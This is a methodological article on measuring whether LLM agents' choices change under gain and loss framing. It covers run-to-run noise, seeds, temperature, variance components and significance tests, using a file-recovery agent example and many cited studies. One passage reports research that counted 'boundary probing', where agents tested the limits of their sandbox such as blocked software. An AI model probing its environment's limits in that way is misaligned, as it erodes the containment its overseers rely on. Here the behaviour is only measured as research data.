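If an agent chooses an option at rates of 0.80 in one frame and 0.70 in the other, the flip rate between frames is 0.38 and the average retest baseline is 0.37. The 10-point shift in choices raises the flip rate only one point above the baseline, while a 50-point shift would raise it 25 points.

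The baseline flip rate has to include both frames. Under the loss frame alone it is 0.42, higher than the flip rate of 0.38 between frames. Someone who used only that baseline would conclude that changing the frame made the agent more consistent.

Bellibatlu and colleagues give the excess for any number of options as half the sum of the squared differences between the choice rates. They point out that this sum is positive whenever the rates differ at all. The experimenter therefore has to look at the size of the excess, not just whether it is above zero.

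The flip rate can also depend on how finely the experimenter divides the outcomes. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the five coherence ratings into two groups, rewording lowered agreement by 7.4 points instead of 18.1. Many of the flips had been between neighboring ratings.

The flip rate is more useful when a frame pushes choices in different directions in different scenarios. Suppose the choice rate falls from 90% to 50% in one scenario and rises from 50% to 90% in another. The average difference is zero, but the flip rate exceeds the baseline by 16 points in both. Looking at the difference in each scenario would also reveal these shifts, along with their direction.

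### Extreme wordings and different routes

The worst-case gap matters to an owner who will use only one wording and doesn't know which, but sampling noise inflates it. Suppose the agent's true choice rate is 70% for all five wordings of a frame. With 20 runs per wording, the observed rates have a standard deviation of about 10 points, and the gap between the highest and lowest averages about 24 points. The average gap rises to about 32 points with ten such wordings, and falls to about 7 with five wordings and 200 runs on each. An observed gap therefore means little until the experimenter compares it with the gap that noise alone would produce.

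Measures of the agent's route use the whole list of its actions. Rabanser and colleagues used two in their study of agent reliability on two sets of tasks. The first is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into another. They divided this distance by the length of the longer sequence. The second is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which ignores order and compares how often each kind of action occurs. It is 0 for identical mixes and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 for mixes that share no kinds of action.

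Suppose the file-recovery agent lists the folder, reads the disk report and launches the certain procedure. The table compares this run with two others.

| Other run | Levenshtein distance | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the report, lists the folder, launches the certain procedure | 0.67 | 0 |
| Lists the folder, reads the report, launches the gamble | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The run with the opposite decision is the closer match by Levenshtein distance. In a run of 20 steps, a different final choice would change the normalized distance by only 0.05. If sequences differ more between frames than within them, these measures can show that a frame changed how the agent investigated the problem, but the choice itself still has to be recorded separately.

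### Equal accuracy on different tasks

Studies of agents often report success rates instead of choices. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to paraphrasing with the ratio

R_prompt = min(Acc_para / Acc_0, 1)

where *Acc_0* is the agent's accuracy on the original tasks and *Acc_para* its accuracy on the paraphrased ones. A score of 1 means that overall performance didn't fall, but individual results may still have changed. If an agent solves tasks 1 to 5 in their original form and only tasks 6 to 10 after paraphrasing, its accuracy is 50% both times and the ratio is 1, even though the result of every task has reversed.

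The cap at 1 also hides improvements. An agent whose accuracy rises from 50% to 80% gets the same score as one whose accuracy stays at 50%. The cap makes sense if the only concern is whether paraphrasing makes an agent worse, but an invariance test has to count changes in both directions.

The file-recovery scenario has no correct answer, so the ratio doesn't apply directly. If someone labeled the certain procedure correct, an agent that chose it 80% of the time under the gain frame and 70% under the loss frame would score 0.875 if the gain frame were the original and 1 if the loss frame were.

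### When one behavior changes and the outcome doesn't

Measuring only an agent's final output can miss other ways it reacts to a new wording. Kozachek and Srivastava sorted runs by whether the agent had, by the end, written nothing, generic filler, material that agreed with the records, or material that contradicted them. They also counted boundary probing, meaning turns in which the agent tested or discussed the limits of its environment, such as blocked software.

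To check the effect of wording, the researchers gave two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two rewordings of each of two open-ended prompts. For example, "Do what you want." became "It is entirely up to you what you do." In the nearly empty sandbox, one model's boundary probing fell from 2.7–3.7 turns per run to 0.0–0.1. The broader pattern of its behavior, including whether it produced anything and how much it explored, stayed the same. A test that recorded only what the agent produced would have missed this drop.

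In the folders of public-service records, each model also produced the same kind of output under every new wording. Llama wrote only filler, and any files Qwen wrote agreed with the records. But these categories are broad. In the folder for a college's course catalog, the share of Qwen's runs that ended with a file that agreed with the records ranged from 0% to 50% across the four new wordings. Qwen said it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original "Do what you want.", 0% with one new version of that prompt and 100% with the other.

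Some of these changes may not come from the wording. In the city budget folder, the share of runs in which Llama produced something rose from 53% with the original prompt to between 80% and 100% with the new versions. When Kozachek and Srivastava later reran the original prompt unchanged, the share was also 100%. They didn't rerun the original sandbox prompt, so something other than the wording may also have contributed to the drop in boundary probing.

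The file-recovery agent could likewise keep choosing the certain procedure at the same rate but stop reading the disk report before it acts. The experimenter should name the main measure before the first run, list any other behaviors to record, and claim invariance only for the behaviors measured.

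## Measuring run-to-run noise across seeds and temperatures

Before attributing a change of choice to a frame, the experimenter needs to know how often the choice changes when the text and the disk stay the same. The file-recovery agent could take the certain procedure in one run and gamble in the next for at least four reasons: the software samples tokens at random, rounding errors vary with server load, the environment may contain random events, and the provider may have changed the model.

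### Why identical requests give different results

Sampling is deliberate, and setting the temperature to 0 turns it off. The other sources remain.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. If a computer keeps three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 disappears in the rounding, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A language model's token scores come from many such sums. To save time, servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size, which varies with the server's load, can change the order of the additions. The company Thinking Machines, quoted by Willison (2025), considers this variation the main reason that hosted models give different answers to the same request.

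The errors are tiny, but at temperature 0 they can decide which of two nearly equally probable tokens the model picks. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that continues with "eggs" at a probability of 0.500 or "butter" at 0.499. A shift of one thousandth can reverse the order, and everything the model writes afterward depends on the new word.

An agent's success rate can vary between runs even at temperature 0. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models in two agent programs on 500 software-repair tasks, ten times each. In one of the programs, Qwen3-32B's success rate at temperature 0 ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. The spread at temperature 0 was never smaller than at the developers' recommended temperature. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, so small differences between the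 two settings mean little, but a fully repeatable agent would have had no spread. Some of the variation may have come from the tools rather than the model.

Someone who runs a model on their own hardware can remove the rounding differences with special software, as Thinking Machines did for Qwen3-8B. If the environment is also fixed, repeating a run at temperature 0 adds no information, because the agent makes the same choice every time it gets the same text. The experimenter can learn more only by writing new texts. Joshi and colleagues similarly object that deterministic systems hide the range of things a model might do by giving only one output per prompt.

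Rounding also affects outputs at higher temperatures. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four small models alongside varying numbers of other requests. Token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 shifted much less. In a test of choice rates, shifts that vary independently from run to run do little harm. If the agent's probability of taking the certain procedure is 69% in half the runs and 71% in the other half, the overall rate is still 70%. A shift that lasts for hours is a bigger problem, because one frame may get more of the affected runs.

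### Why a shared seed doesn't pair two prompts

A sampling seed fixes only the random numbers, and the same number can lead to different choices in two prompts. Giving the gain run and the loss run the same seed therefore doesn't guarantee that any difference between them comes from the text.

Suppose the agent answers with one letter, and the software draws a number *u* between 0 and 1 and picks A if *u* is below the probability of A. The agent chooses the certain procedure, which is option A in the gain text, 70% of the time under both frames, so the frame has no effect.

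| Order of options in the loss text | Flip rate with a shared seed | Flip rate with separate seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Certain procedure is A | 0% | 42% |
| Certain procedure is B | 60% | 42% |

In the second row, a *u* below 0.3 produces the letter A in both runs, but A is the certain procedure in one and the gamble in the other. A *u* above 0.7 produces B in both, so the choices again differ. The shared seed can thus make an indifferent agent look perfectly consistent or highly inconsistent, depending on the order of the options. If one text leads the agent to write an extra word before its answer, the letter depends on a different random number and the runs are no longer paired.

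Sharing a seed among many prompts also makes their results correlated. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, had small models answer sets of questions over 30 to 100 rounds. When every answer had its own seed, Ali found no sign that models tended to get particular questions right or wrong in the same rounds. When all the questions in a round shared a seed, clear groups of such questions appeared, and in Qwen2.5-7B the questions in a group mostly had the same correct answer letter. Ali recommends giving each sampled answer its own seed. If all 20 texts in the file-recovery grid shared a seed, their results would share some of the same random variation.

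Researchers can use shared randomness if they control how the models draw tokens. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) reports that this reduced the number of samples needed to compare models on benchmark questions by up to 75%. That method shares randomness across different models rather than different prompts, and sending the same seed to a provider doesn't reproduce it.

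### Measuring the retest baseline

The retest baseline requires several runs on every text. If the agent takes the certain procedure in *k* of *n* runs on one text, the share of pairs of those runs that disagree is

F = 2k(n − k) / (n(n − 1))

If the agent chooses the certain option in 14 of 20 runs, 168 of the 380 ordered pairs of runs disagree, or 44%. The experimenter averages this figure over the texts within each frame and then over the two frames.

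The noise estimate needs repeated runs from both frames because one can be much noisier than the other. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts under eight sets of instructions, and ran each set at least twice at temperature 0. Under the default instructions, 21.2% of the outcomes (win, tie or loss) changed between identical runs, compared with 5.6% when the judge gave only a verdict, without reasoning first.

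Between these two sets of instructions, 41.6% of the outcomes differed. This exceeds the baseline by about 20 points if the baseline comes from the default instructions alone, 36 if it comes from the verdict-only instructions, and 28.2 if it is the average of the two. Yorke uses the average for the main figure, as in the earlier formula for the excess.

The baseline also has to come from the same scenarios as the comparison. In Yorke's data, a rerun changed 43.4% of the outcomes that had been exact ties, but only about 5% of those with the clearest winners. The two file-recovery procedures are equally good on average, so a baseline from easier decisions could be much too low.

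Runs of the two frames should be interleaved over time. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which one fixed version of GPT-4o repeatedly did the same physics task at temperature 1. The scores showed no long-term drift, but they varied with the day of the week and the time of day. If all the gain runs took place in the morning and all the loss runs at night, this variation could look like a framing effect. To avoid this, the experimenter can divide the runs into blocks, each containing one run of all 20 texts in a new random order. Anything that changes over time then affects both frames about equally.

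Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so the experimenter should request a dated version, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, and record the version named in each reply. OpenAI's replies can also include a `system_fingerprint`, a code that helps users notice changes. Dated versions are eventually withdrawn too. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), a study of models as judges, could not include an older Gemini model as planned because the cloud platform withdrew it before the comparison.

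Every run needs a new conversation, a restored disk and its own sampling seed. Mehta (2026) points out in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* that runs are no longer independent if they share a database that earlier runs have modified. Random events in the environment should be handled the same way when comparing frames as when comparing repeated runs of one text. If each gain-frame run faces the same disk events as its loss-frame partner, the repeated runs of one text should share their disk events too. Otherwise the baseline includes variation from disk events that the frame comparison excludes.

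A cache can also distort the baseline. If a server sometimes returns a stored reply to a repeated request, repeated runs of one text look too consistent. Comparisons between two texts don't get this artificial agreement, so the excess over the baseline is too large. Ayyagari didn't guard against caching and therefore treats the measured flip rates as lower bounds. Adding a different meaningless code to each request would prevent exact repeats. For the file-recovery agent, the code could be a job number, as long as both frames use the same list of numbers.

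### How temperature changes the size of an effect

The size of a framing effect depends on the temperature. If a model answers with a single word, and *d* is the score of the certain procedure minus the score of the gamble, the temperature formula gives the certain procedure a probability of

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

If p is 0.55 at temperature 1, *d* is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. At temperature 0.2, *d*/T is about 1 and p rises to 0.73. Likewise, a rate of 0.45 falls to 0.27. The table shows this calculation for two models. At temperature 1, the first model chooses the certain procedure 55% of the time under one frame and 45% under the other, and the second chooses it 95% and 75% of the time.

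| Temperature | First model, gain and loss | Gap | Second model, gain and loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.5% and 47.5% | 5 points | 81.3% and 63.4% | 18 points |
| 1 | 55% and 45% | 10 points | 95% and 75% | 20 points |
| 0.5 | 59.9% and 40.1% | 20 points | 99.7% and 90% | 10 points |
| 0.2 | 73.2% and 26.8% | 46 points | Over 99.9% and 99.6% | 0.4 points |
| 0 | 100% and 0% | 100 points | 100% and 100% | 0 points |

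At temperature 1, the second model has the larger framing effect. At 0.2, its effect almost vanishes, while the first model looks extremely sensitive to framing. The frames shift the scores by the same amount at every temperature, but lowering the temperature pushes each choice rate away from 50%. This moves two rates further apart if they are on opposite sides of 50%, and eventually brings them together if they are on the same side.

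The formula doesn't apply to an agent that reasons before choosing, because temperature also changes which line of reasoning it follows. Suppose that, at temperature 1, the agent starts by considering the chance to save everything in 60% of runs, and takes the certain procedure in 40% of those runs. In the rest, it starts by considering the guaranteed files, and takes the certain procedure 80% of the time. Overall, it takes the certain procedure in 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 56%, of runs.

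The formula predicts 77% at temperature 0.2 when applied to that overall rate. But if each of the two steps follows the formula separately, the agent starts with the chance to save everything in 88% of runs, and in those runs it takes the certain procedure 12% of the time, so the overall rate falls to 22%. A real agent makes thousands of such draws, so nobody can calculate its behavior at one temperature from its choice rate at another.

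The main experiment should use the temperature at which the owner will run the agent, because choosing temperature 0 to get tidier data can mean testing a different agent. In one of the programs that Bjarnason and colleagues used, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0, while Devstral-2 did about equally well at 0.2 and 0.

Running part of the grid at several temperatures, perhaps 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, shows whether the result depends on temperature. The experimenter should name the main temperature in advance and report the others separately, since an experimenter who chose afterward could pick the one with the smallest gap.

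It is also worth checking that the temperature setting works. Mehta found that Gemini 3 Pro took identical actions in over 99% of runs at temperature 0.7. The provider's software fully applied the temperature only when the request also set `top_p` below 1, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens. With `top_p` at 0.95, the agent produced an average of 3.2 different action sequences in ten runs.

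### Noise in agents and judges

Mehta ran four agents ten times on each of 200 questions that require facts from several articles, for a total of 8,000 runs at temperature 0.7. The agents could search for articles, retrieve them and submit an answer. Ten runs on the same question produced an average of 2.3 different action sequences for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lowest of the four, and 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B, the highest. On half of the questions, Llama's runs had diverged by the second step.

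A smaller test with 20 questions and five runs each covered three temperatures. The table gives the average number of different action sequences.

| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

Two of the models took exactly the same actions every time at temperature 0, at least in this small sample, while Llama's actions varied about as much as at 0.3. So temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical runs, though some agents come close. These figures can't be compared with the ones from ten runs, because more runs give more chances to see a new sequence of actions.

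Agents vary more in the details of their actions than in the kinds of action they take. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting. The temperature was 1, and the simulated tools always gave the same reply to the same request, so the differences had to come from the models. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sequences of tools had an average similarity of 0.87, while the inputs to those tools averaged only 0.69. The second figure also drops when two runs use different tools at the same step, so it doesn't measure inputs alone.

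This difference matters when designing the tools. Yagubyan found that variation in the inputs was only weakly related to whether an agent completed its task. But if the file-recovery agent had a single tool, `run_procedure`, with A or B as its input, the whole decision would be in the input. A measure that compared only tool names would show perfect consistency even if the agent changed its choice in half the runs.

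Vague instructions made the agents less consistent. Similarity of inputs averaged 0.52 on deliberately ambiguous tasks and 0.72 on the other tasks. This suggests that decisions with no right answer may also be noisier than most tasks, although neither Yagubyan nor Mehta measured choices between equally good options.

Models that act as judges make a single choice, which is closer to what a framing test records. Ayyagari had four judges compare or score the answers of ten models, two of which were also judges, and repeated every judgment ten times at temperature 0. The platform reported the same version of each judge throughout. When the judges compared two answers, the flip rate between repeats ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so one judge's baseline is a poor guide to another's.

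An average flip rate can also hide noise that is concentrated in a minority of comparisons. In a pilot with 50 comparisons, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a flip rate of 6.4%. It gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 40 of them, while on the other ten, about a third of the pairs of runs disagreed. An experimenter who happened to test only those 40 would have concluded that the judge was perfectly consistent.

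### One run per rewording

Studies that run each text only once can mistake run-to-run noise for sensitivity to wording. In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, de Zarzà and colleagues gave seven models 19 problems in science, mathematics and economics, each in eight forms, with one run per form at temperature 0.7. They scored each reply by how similar its embedding was to that of a reference solution, and counted it as stable if its score was within 0.05 of the score on the original problem. The share of stable replies ranged from 27.0% for gpt-oss-20b to 79.6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

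Noise alone could make one model seem more sensitive to rewording than another. Suppose rewording affects neither model, but each model's score on a given problem varies from run to run, following a normal distribution. If the standard deviation is 0.1, two runs will land within 0.05 of each other only 28% of the time. If it is 0.03, they will do so 76% of the time. A measured difference between the two models could therefore come mainly from how much their replies vary even when the wording stays the same.

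One of the eight forms is a control that leaves the problem unchanged. If the control is a second run of the original, it measures this noise, and comparing the average change under a rewording with the average change under the control can reveal large effects. For example, adding a contrast with other situations lowered gpt-oss-120b's average score by 0.449. If scores varied with a standard deviation of 0.1, an average over 19 problems would typically be off by only about 0.03. Noise is therefore unlikely to explain the drop, but the researchers note that this form doesn't strictly preserve the meaning.

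The control is much less useful for small effects. If a model's repeats were stable 80% of the time in the long run, anywhere from 12 to 18 out of 19 repeats could easily be stable. For a single problem, the control provides only one difference, which isn't enough to tell whether a particular rewording mattered.

A control also can't correct for an unrepresentative first run. All seven rewordings of a problem are compared with the same reply to the original, so if that reply happened to score 0.1 above the model's average, each rewording would appear to lower the score by about 0.1 even if rewording had no effect. A control also can't show that the rewordings kept the problem the same, or that similarity to a reference solution is a good measure of the answer.

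The published stability rates seem to include the controls, because each rate matches a whole number of cases out of 152, the total for 19 controls and seven altered forms of each. If all 19 of Qwen3-30B-A3B's controls were stable, it was stable on 102 of the 133 altered cases, or 77%.

De Zarzà and colleagues defend single runs as realistic, since a user normally asks once, but they also list them as a limitation and recommend repeated sampling. Estimating how much the wording matters requires several runs. With the same eight runs per problem, they could have run the original and one rewording four times each. That would have covered fewer kinds of rewording but shown how much each model's replies varied on each text.

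## Separating framing effects from wording and noise

After the main runs, the experimenter has choices from several scenarios, with two frames per scenario, several wordings per frame and several runs per wording. If the agent took the certain option more often under the gain frame, the cause could be the frame, the particular wordings, the particular scenarios or chance. A statistical model can estimate how much each contributes.

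### One equation for all the sources

Let *p* be the probability that the agent takes the certain option in scenario *s* when it reads wording *k* of frame *f*. The equation describes the log-odds of that choice, which is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p):

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·x + u_s + v_s·x + w_sfk

Here *x* is ½ for the gain frame and −½ for the loss frame.

| Term | Meaning | Type |
|---|---|---|
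| a | The agent's average tendency to take the certain option | Fixed |
| b | The average effect of the frame | Fixed |
| u_s | How much more this scenario favors the certain option than the average scenario does | Random |
| v_s | How far the frame's effect in this scenario departs from the average effect | Random |
| w_sfk | How far this wording departs from the average wording of its frame | Random |

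If *a* is 0.85 and *b* is 0.5, the agent in a typical scenario takes the certain option about 75% of the time under the gain frame and 65% under the loss frame. In a scenario where *v_s* is −0.5, the frame has no effect. The equation has no separate term for run-to-run noise because it gives a probability, and each run is one draw with that probability. Using log-odds keeps every predicted rate between 0% and 100%, which is one reason Baayen, in *Statistics in Psycholinguistics*, favors logistic models for yes-or-no data.

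The random terms represent things the experimenter sampled, here the scenarios and wordings. Someone else would have written different ones, and the conclusion should cover those too. The frame is fixed because the experiment is only about these two frames. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, also treats the language model and the temperature as fixed, since researchers choose a model deliberately and set a temperature much as they would a dose. An equation with both fixed and random terms is a mixed-effects model. For each random term, the software estimates a variance, called a variance component, which measures how widely the term's values spread.

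The design determines which terms the software can estimate separately. If each scenario has only one wording per frame, the software can't separate an unusually strong framing effect in that scenario from the effect of an odd wording. If every scenario uses the same five templates, the equation also needs a term for each template, because any quirk in a template phrase such as "is sure to lose" will recur in every scenario.

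Leaving out *v_s* is a common mistake. *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) recommends including every random term the design justifies. Their 2011 preprint reported that models with only terms like *u_s* can produce far too many false positives. In reply, *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* (Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues, 2015) pointed out that the fullest model can make real effects harder to detect. For a framing test, *v_s* should stay in, because scenarios may well differ in how much the frame matters.

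### Estimating the effect of wording by hand

A short calculation gives a rough estimate of the wording component without special software. Suppose the experimenter writes ten wordings of the gain frame for the file-recovery agent and runs each 20 times. The average choice rate is 0.70. If all ten wordings had the same true rate, chance alone would give their observed rates a standard deviation of

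√(0.7 × 0.3 / 20) = 0.102

or about 10 points. The observed rates have a standard deviation of 12 points. Variances add up when their sources are independent, so the experimenter subtracts the squares:

√(12² − 10.2²) ≈ 6 points

The wordings themselves therefore seem to shift the choice rate by about 6 points, half of what the raw spread suggests.

This estimate is very uncertain. Even if wording had no effect, ten observed rates would have a standard deviation of 12 points or more about one time in five. With 200 runs per wording, chance would contribute only 3 points, and a true wording effect of 6 points would produce an observed spread of about 7, which chance alone would almost never produce. If the observed spread is smaller than chance predicts, the subtraction gives a negative number and the experimenter should report an estimate of zero, which doesn't prove that wording has no effect.

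### Treating a few texts as all possible texts

In *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973), Herbert Clark criticized a standard practice in research on language. Experimenters would compare small samples of two kinds of words and test whether the difference would hold for new participants. They then drew conclusions about the two kinds of words in general, without testing whether the difference would hold for new words.

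Social psychologists made the same mistake with other materials. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, give the example of studies that measure attitudes by showing participants photographs of Black and white people. The photographs are a sample of those the researchers could have used, but few analyses account for this. The usual analysis treats participants as random and materials as fixed (*Psychological Statistics* blog, 2012). Judd and colleagues show that treating materials as fixed can seriously bias the results, and they recommend mixed-effects models with random terms for both participants and materials.

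In an agent test, runs correspond to participants and texts to photographs. Suppose the frame has no effect, but the choice rate varies across wordings with a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. The experimenter uses five unrelated wordings per frame, pools the runs without accounting for wording, and tests for a difference between frames at the 5% level. The standard error in the table is the typical error in the estimated difference between frames.

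| Runs per wording | Standard error if wordings are ignored | Actual standard error | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.5 points | 7.5 points | 9% |
| 100 | 2.9 points | 4.8 points | 23% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 3.9 points | 65% |

Adding runs makes the problem worse, because it shrinks the error that the experimenter calculates but not the error from wording. A chance difference between two sets of five sentences then looks more convincing. A false-positive rate of 65% is 13 times the intended 5%. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found in simulations that tests of this kind could produce at least ten times the intended rate in extreme cases.

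Messing found the same pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. Three language models judged 4,676 of these comparisons under five versions of their instructions. Messing then used results from one judge and one version to calculate 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value 95% of the time. With 100 comparisons, the intervals did reasonably well, but with 2,000 they contained the average over all judges and versions only 78% of the time. Some of that shortfall comes from the choice of judge rather than the wording.

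Careful matching reduces the problem. Seminar slides by Schuurman (2011) summarize a reply to Clark in which Raaijmakers and colleagues argued that experimenters rarely pick materials independently for each condition and that matching them removes much of the bias. The file-recovery grid already matches its gain and loss texts, but it has only five pairs, and a sixth might give a different result.

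Treating texts as fixed is sometimes right. If the recovery software can print only ten different disk reports and the experimenter has tested all ten, there are no other texts to generalize to.

### Flipping signs at random

A mixed-effects model relies on assumptions, such as normally distributed random terms, that the experimenter can't check properly with few scenarios. A sign-flip test relies on fewer assumptions. For each scenario, the experimenter averages the choice rates over the wordings of each frame, then subtracts the loss-frame average from the gain-frame average. If the frame has no effect, this difference is as likely to be 10 points above zero as 10 points below.

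Suppose eight scenarios give differences of 24, 16, −6, 30, 10, 18, −4 and 8 points, an average of 12. The experimenter keeps the sizes but uses a computer to try every combination of plus and minus signs, recalculating the average each time. Eight differences allow 2⁸ = 256 combinations, and 12 of them give an average of at least 12 points in either direction. The *p*-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the frame has no effect, is 12/256, or 4.7%. With many more scenarios, the computer would try a random selection of perhaps 10,000 combinations instead.

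Pooling all the runs would give a very different answer. With five wordings per frame and 20 runs per wording, the eight scenarios produce 800 runs under each frame. If those runs were independent, a 12-point difference at choice rates near 70% would have a *p*-value below one in a million. But all 200 runs of a scenario share that scenario's response to the frame, the term *v_s*, so the experiment has eight observations instead of 1,600 for a claim about scenarios in general.

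Published results for agents can have this flaw. Messing reanalyzed Terminal-Bench 2.0, which ranks models by how well they complete 89 tasks on the command line. The published intervals reflect only variation between repeated attempts at the same tasks, and they don't overlap for four of the 16 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking. After Messing allowed for variation between tasks and between the programs that run the agents, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

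The sign-flip test needs at least six scenarios to reach the 5% level, because with five the smallest possible *p*-value is 2/32, or 6.25%. An experimenter who has only the file-recovery scenario could flip the signs of the differences between matched wordings, but the result would apply only to that scenario, and the test would need a sixth pair of wordings because the grid has only five.

The test also can't correct for the wording of a template that every scenario shares. An off-putting phrase in the loss template would push all the differences in the same direction, just as a framing effect would. The experimenter needs to word each scenario differently, or use several templates and a mixed-effects model with a term for each template.

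### How much variance comes from prompts

Three studies from 2026 estimate how much of the variation in language models' results comes from the prompt. Their estimates range from under 1% to about half, partly because the studies measure different things.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions in standard tests without changing the right answers. They added typos, stray spaces, quotation marks, personas and paraphrases. If *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its variance splits into two parts:

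Var(Y) = variance between questions + average variance within a question

If a model answers a question correctly under a fraction *q* of the variants, the variance within that question is q(1 − q). A model that gets half the questions right under every variant and the other half wrong under every variant has variance only between questions, while one that gets every question right under half of its variants has variance only within questions. Romanou and colleagues call the within-question share of the total variance the brittleness score. It was about half for most of the open-weight models and over 25% for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

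These scores are upper bounds on the effect of the prompt. Romanou and colleagues ran each variant of each question once, so a wrong answer could come from the variant or from chance. Their full derivation has a third component for variation between runs, but they had to assume it was negligible, and they acknowledge that any such variation is counted in the prompt component. The error could be large in principle, because a model that ignored all the alterations and answered every question correctly in a random 70% of runs would have a brittleness score close to 100%.

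Most of the loss in accuracy also came from changes that a framing experiment would avoid. Adding five quotation marks to each end of the prompt cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 43% to 22%. Paraphrasing raised it by two to three points and had little effect on most of the other models, although GPT-5 lost about five points.

Messing had three models answer 200 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, using four versions of the prompt, three temperatures and eight repeats. The repeats make it possible to separate noise from the prompt's effect. Terms involving the prompt accounted for only 2.7% of the variance, and accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four versions.

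This is consistent with *Brittlebench*, because Messing's percentages refer to the variance of the overall average score, while *Brittlebench* decomposes the variance of individual answers. A new wording can change many individual answers without changing the average.

Messing also left out a fifth version of the MMLU prompt, which didn't tell the models to answer with a letter. The software cut off many of the replies before they reached an answer. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%. One faulty version can therefore dominate a variance component, and fitting a mixed-effects model won't reveal the fault.

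In a separate analysis of the AILuminate safety test, three models judged whether chatbots' replies were safe. The wording of the judges' instructions accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance, but another 12.4% came from judges reacting differently to the same rewording.

*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) used the most repeats. The researchers asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, running each model 100 times on each of ten prompts. Software counted the ideas and scored their originality.

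| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Particular combinations of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated runs of one prompt on one model | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The prompt's 36.4% share of the variance in originality reflects differences in strategy as well as wording, so it doesn't measure sensitivity to wording. Five of the ten prompts used deliberate strategies, such as telling the model that it was the most creative person on the planet, and some of these raised the scores considerably. The four prompts with minor changes, including a rephrasing and one with typos, scored about the same as the original. A variance component depends on the mix of texts used to estimate it, so the experimenter should estimate a wording component only from prompts that give the same instructions.

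Haase and colleagues cite Judd and colleagues' argument against treating a single run as representative of a prompt, but their own confidence interval for the prompt's share, 35.8% to 37.1%, has a related weakness. They calculated it by resampling runs within each combination of model and prompt, so it shows how much the share would vary with new runs of the same ten prompts, but not with ten new prompts, which could give a very different share.

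### A gain-loss study of 240 scenarios

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* combines several of these methods in a direct test of framing. GPT-5 drafted 288 situations in which someone is considering a risky step, such as starting a treatment or investing savings in a friend's company. The researchers selected and refined 240 of them, 60 each from health care, finance, education and careers, and law. They presented each situation in every combination of four probabilities of success (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%) and three frames (gain, loss and neutral), for a total of 2,880 prompts. Seven models answered every prompt once at temperature 0. They had to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain", rate the risk from 1 to 5, and give two other scores.

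The recommendation differed between the gain and loss frames in 2,153 of 6,644 complete sets of answers, or 32.4%. It flipped between "yes" and "no" in only 42 sets. The share of sets in which the recommendation differed ranged from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini.

To get a confidence interval, the researchers drew 240 scenarios at random from the original 240, allowing repeats, and recalculated the rate. They did this 5,000 times and got an interval of 30.5% to 34.4%. Each scenario kept all its answers from every model and probability, which avoids the mistake of pooling.

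That interval still can't show that the frame mattered, because a rate of change can't be negative and random variation alone would also produce an interval above zero. The direction of the changes is better evidence. From the gain frame to the loss frame, the recommendation went from "uncertain" to "no" in 1,301 cases and from "yes" to "uncertain" in 681. These two shifts, both away from taking the step, make up 92% of all the changes. Random variation would have produced about as many shifts toward taking it.

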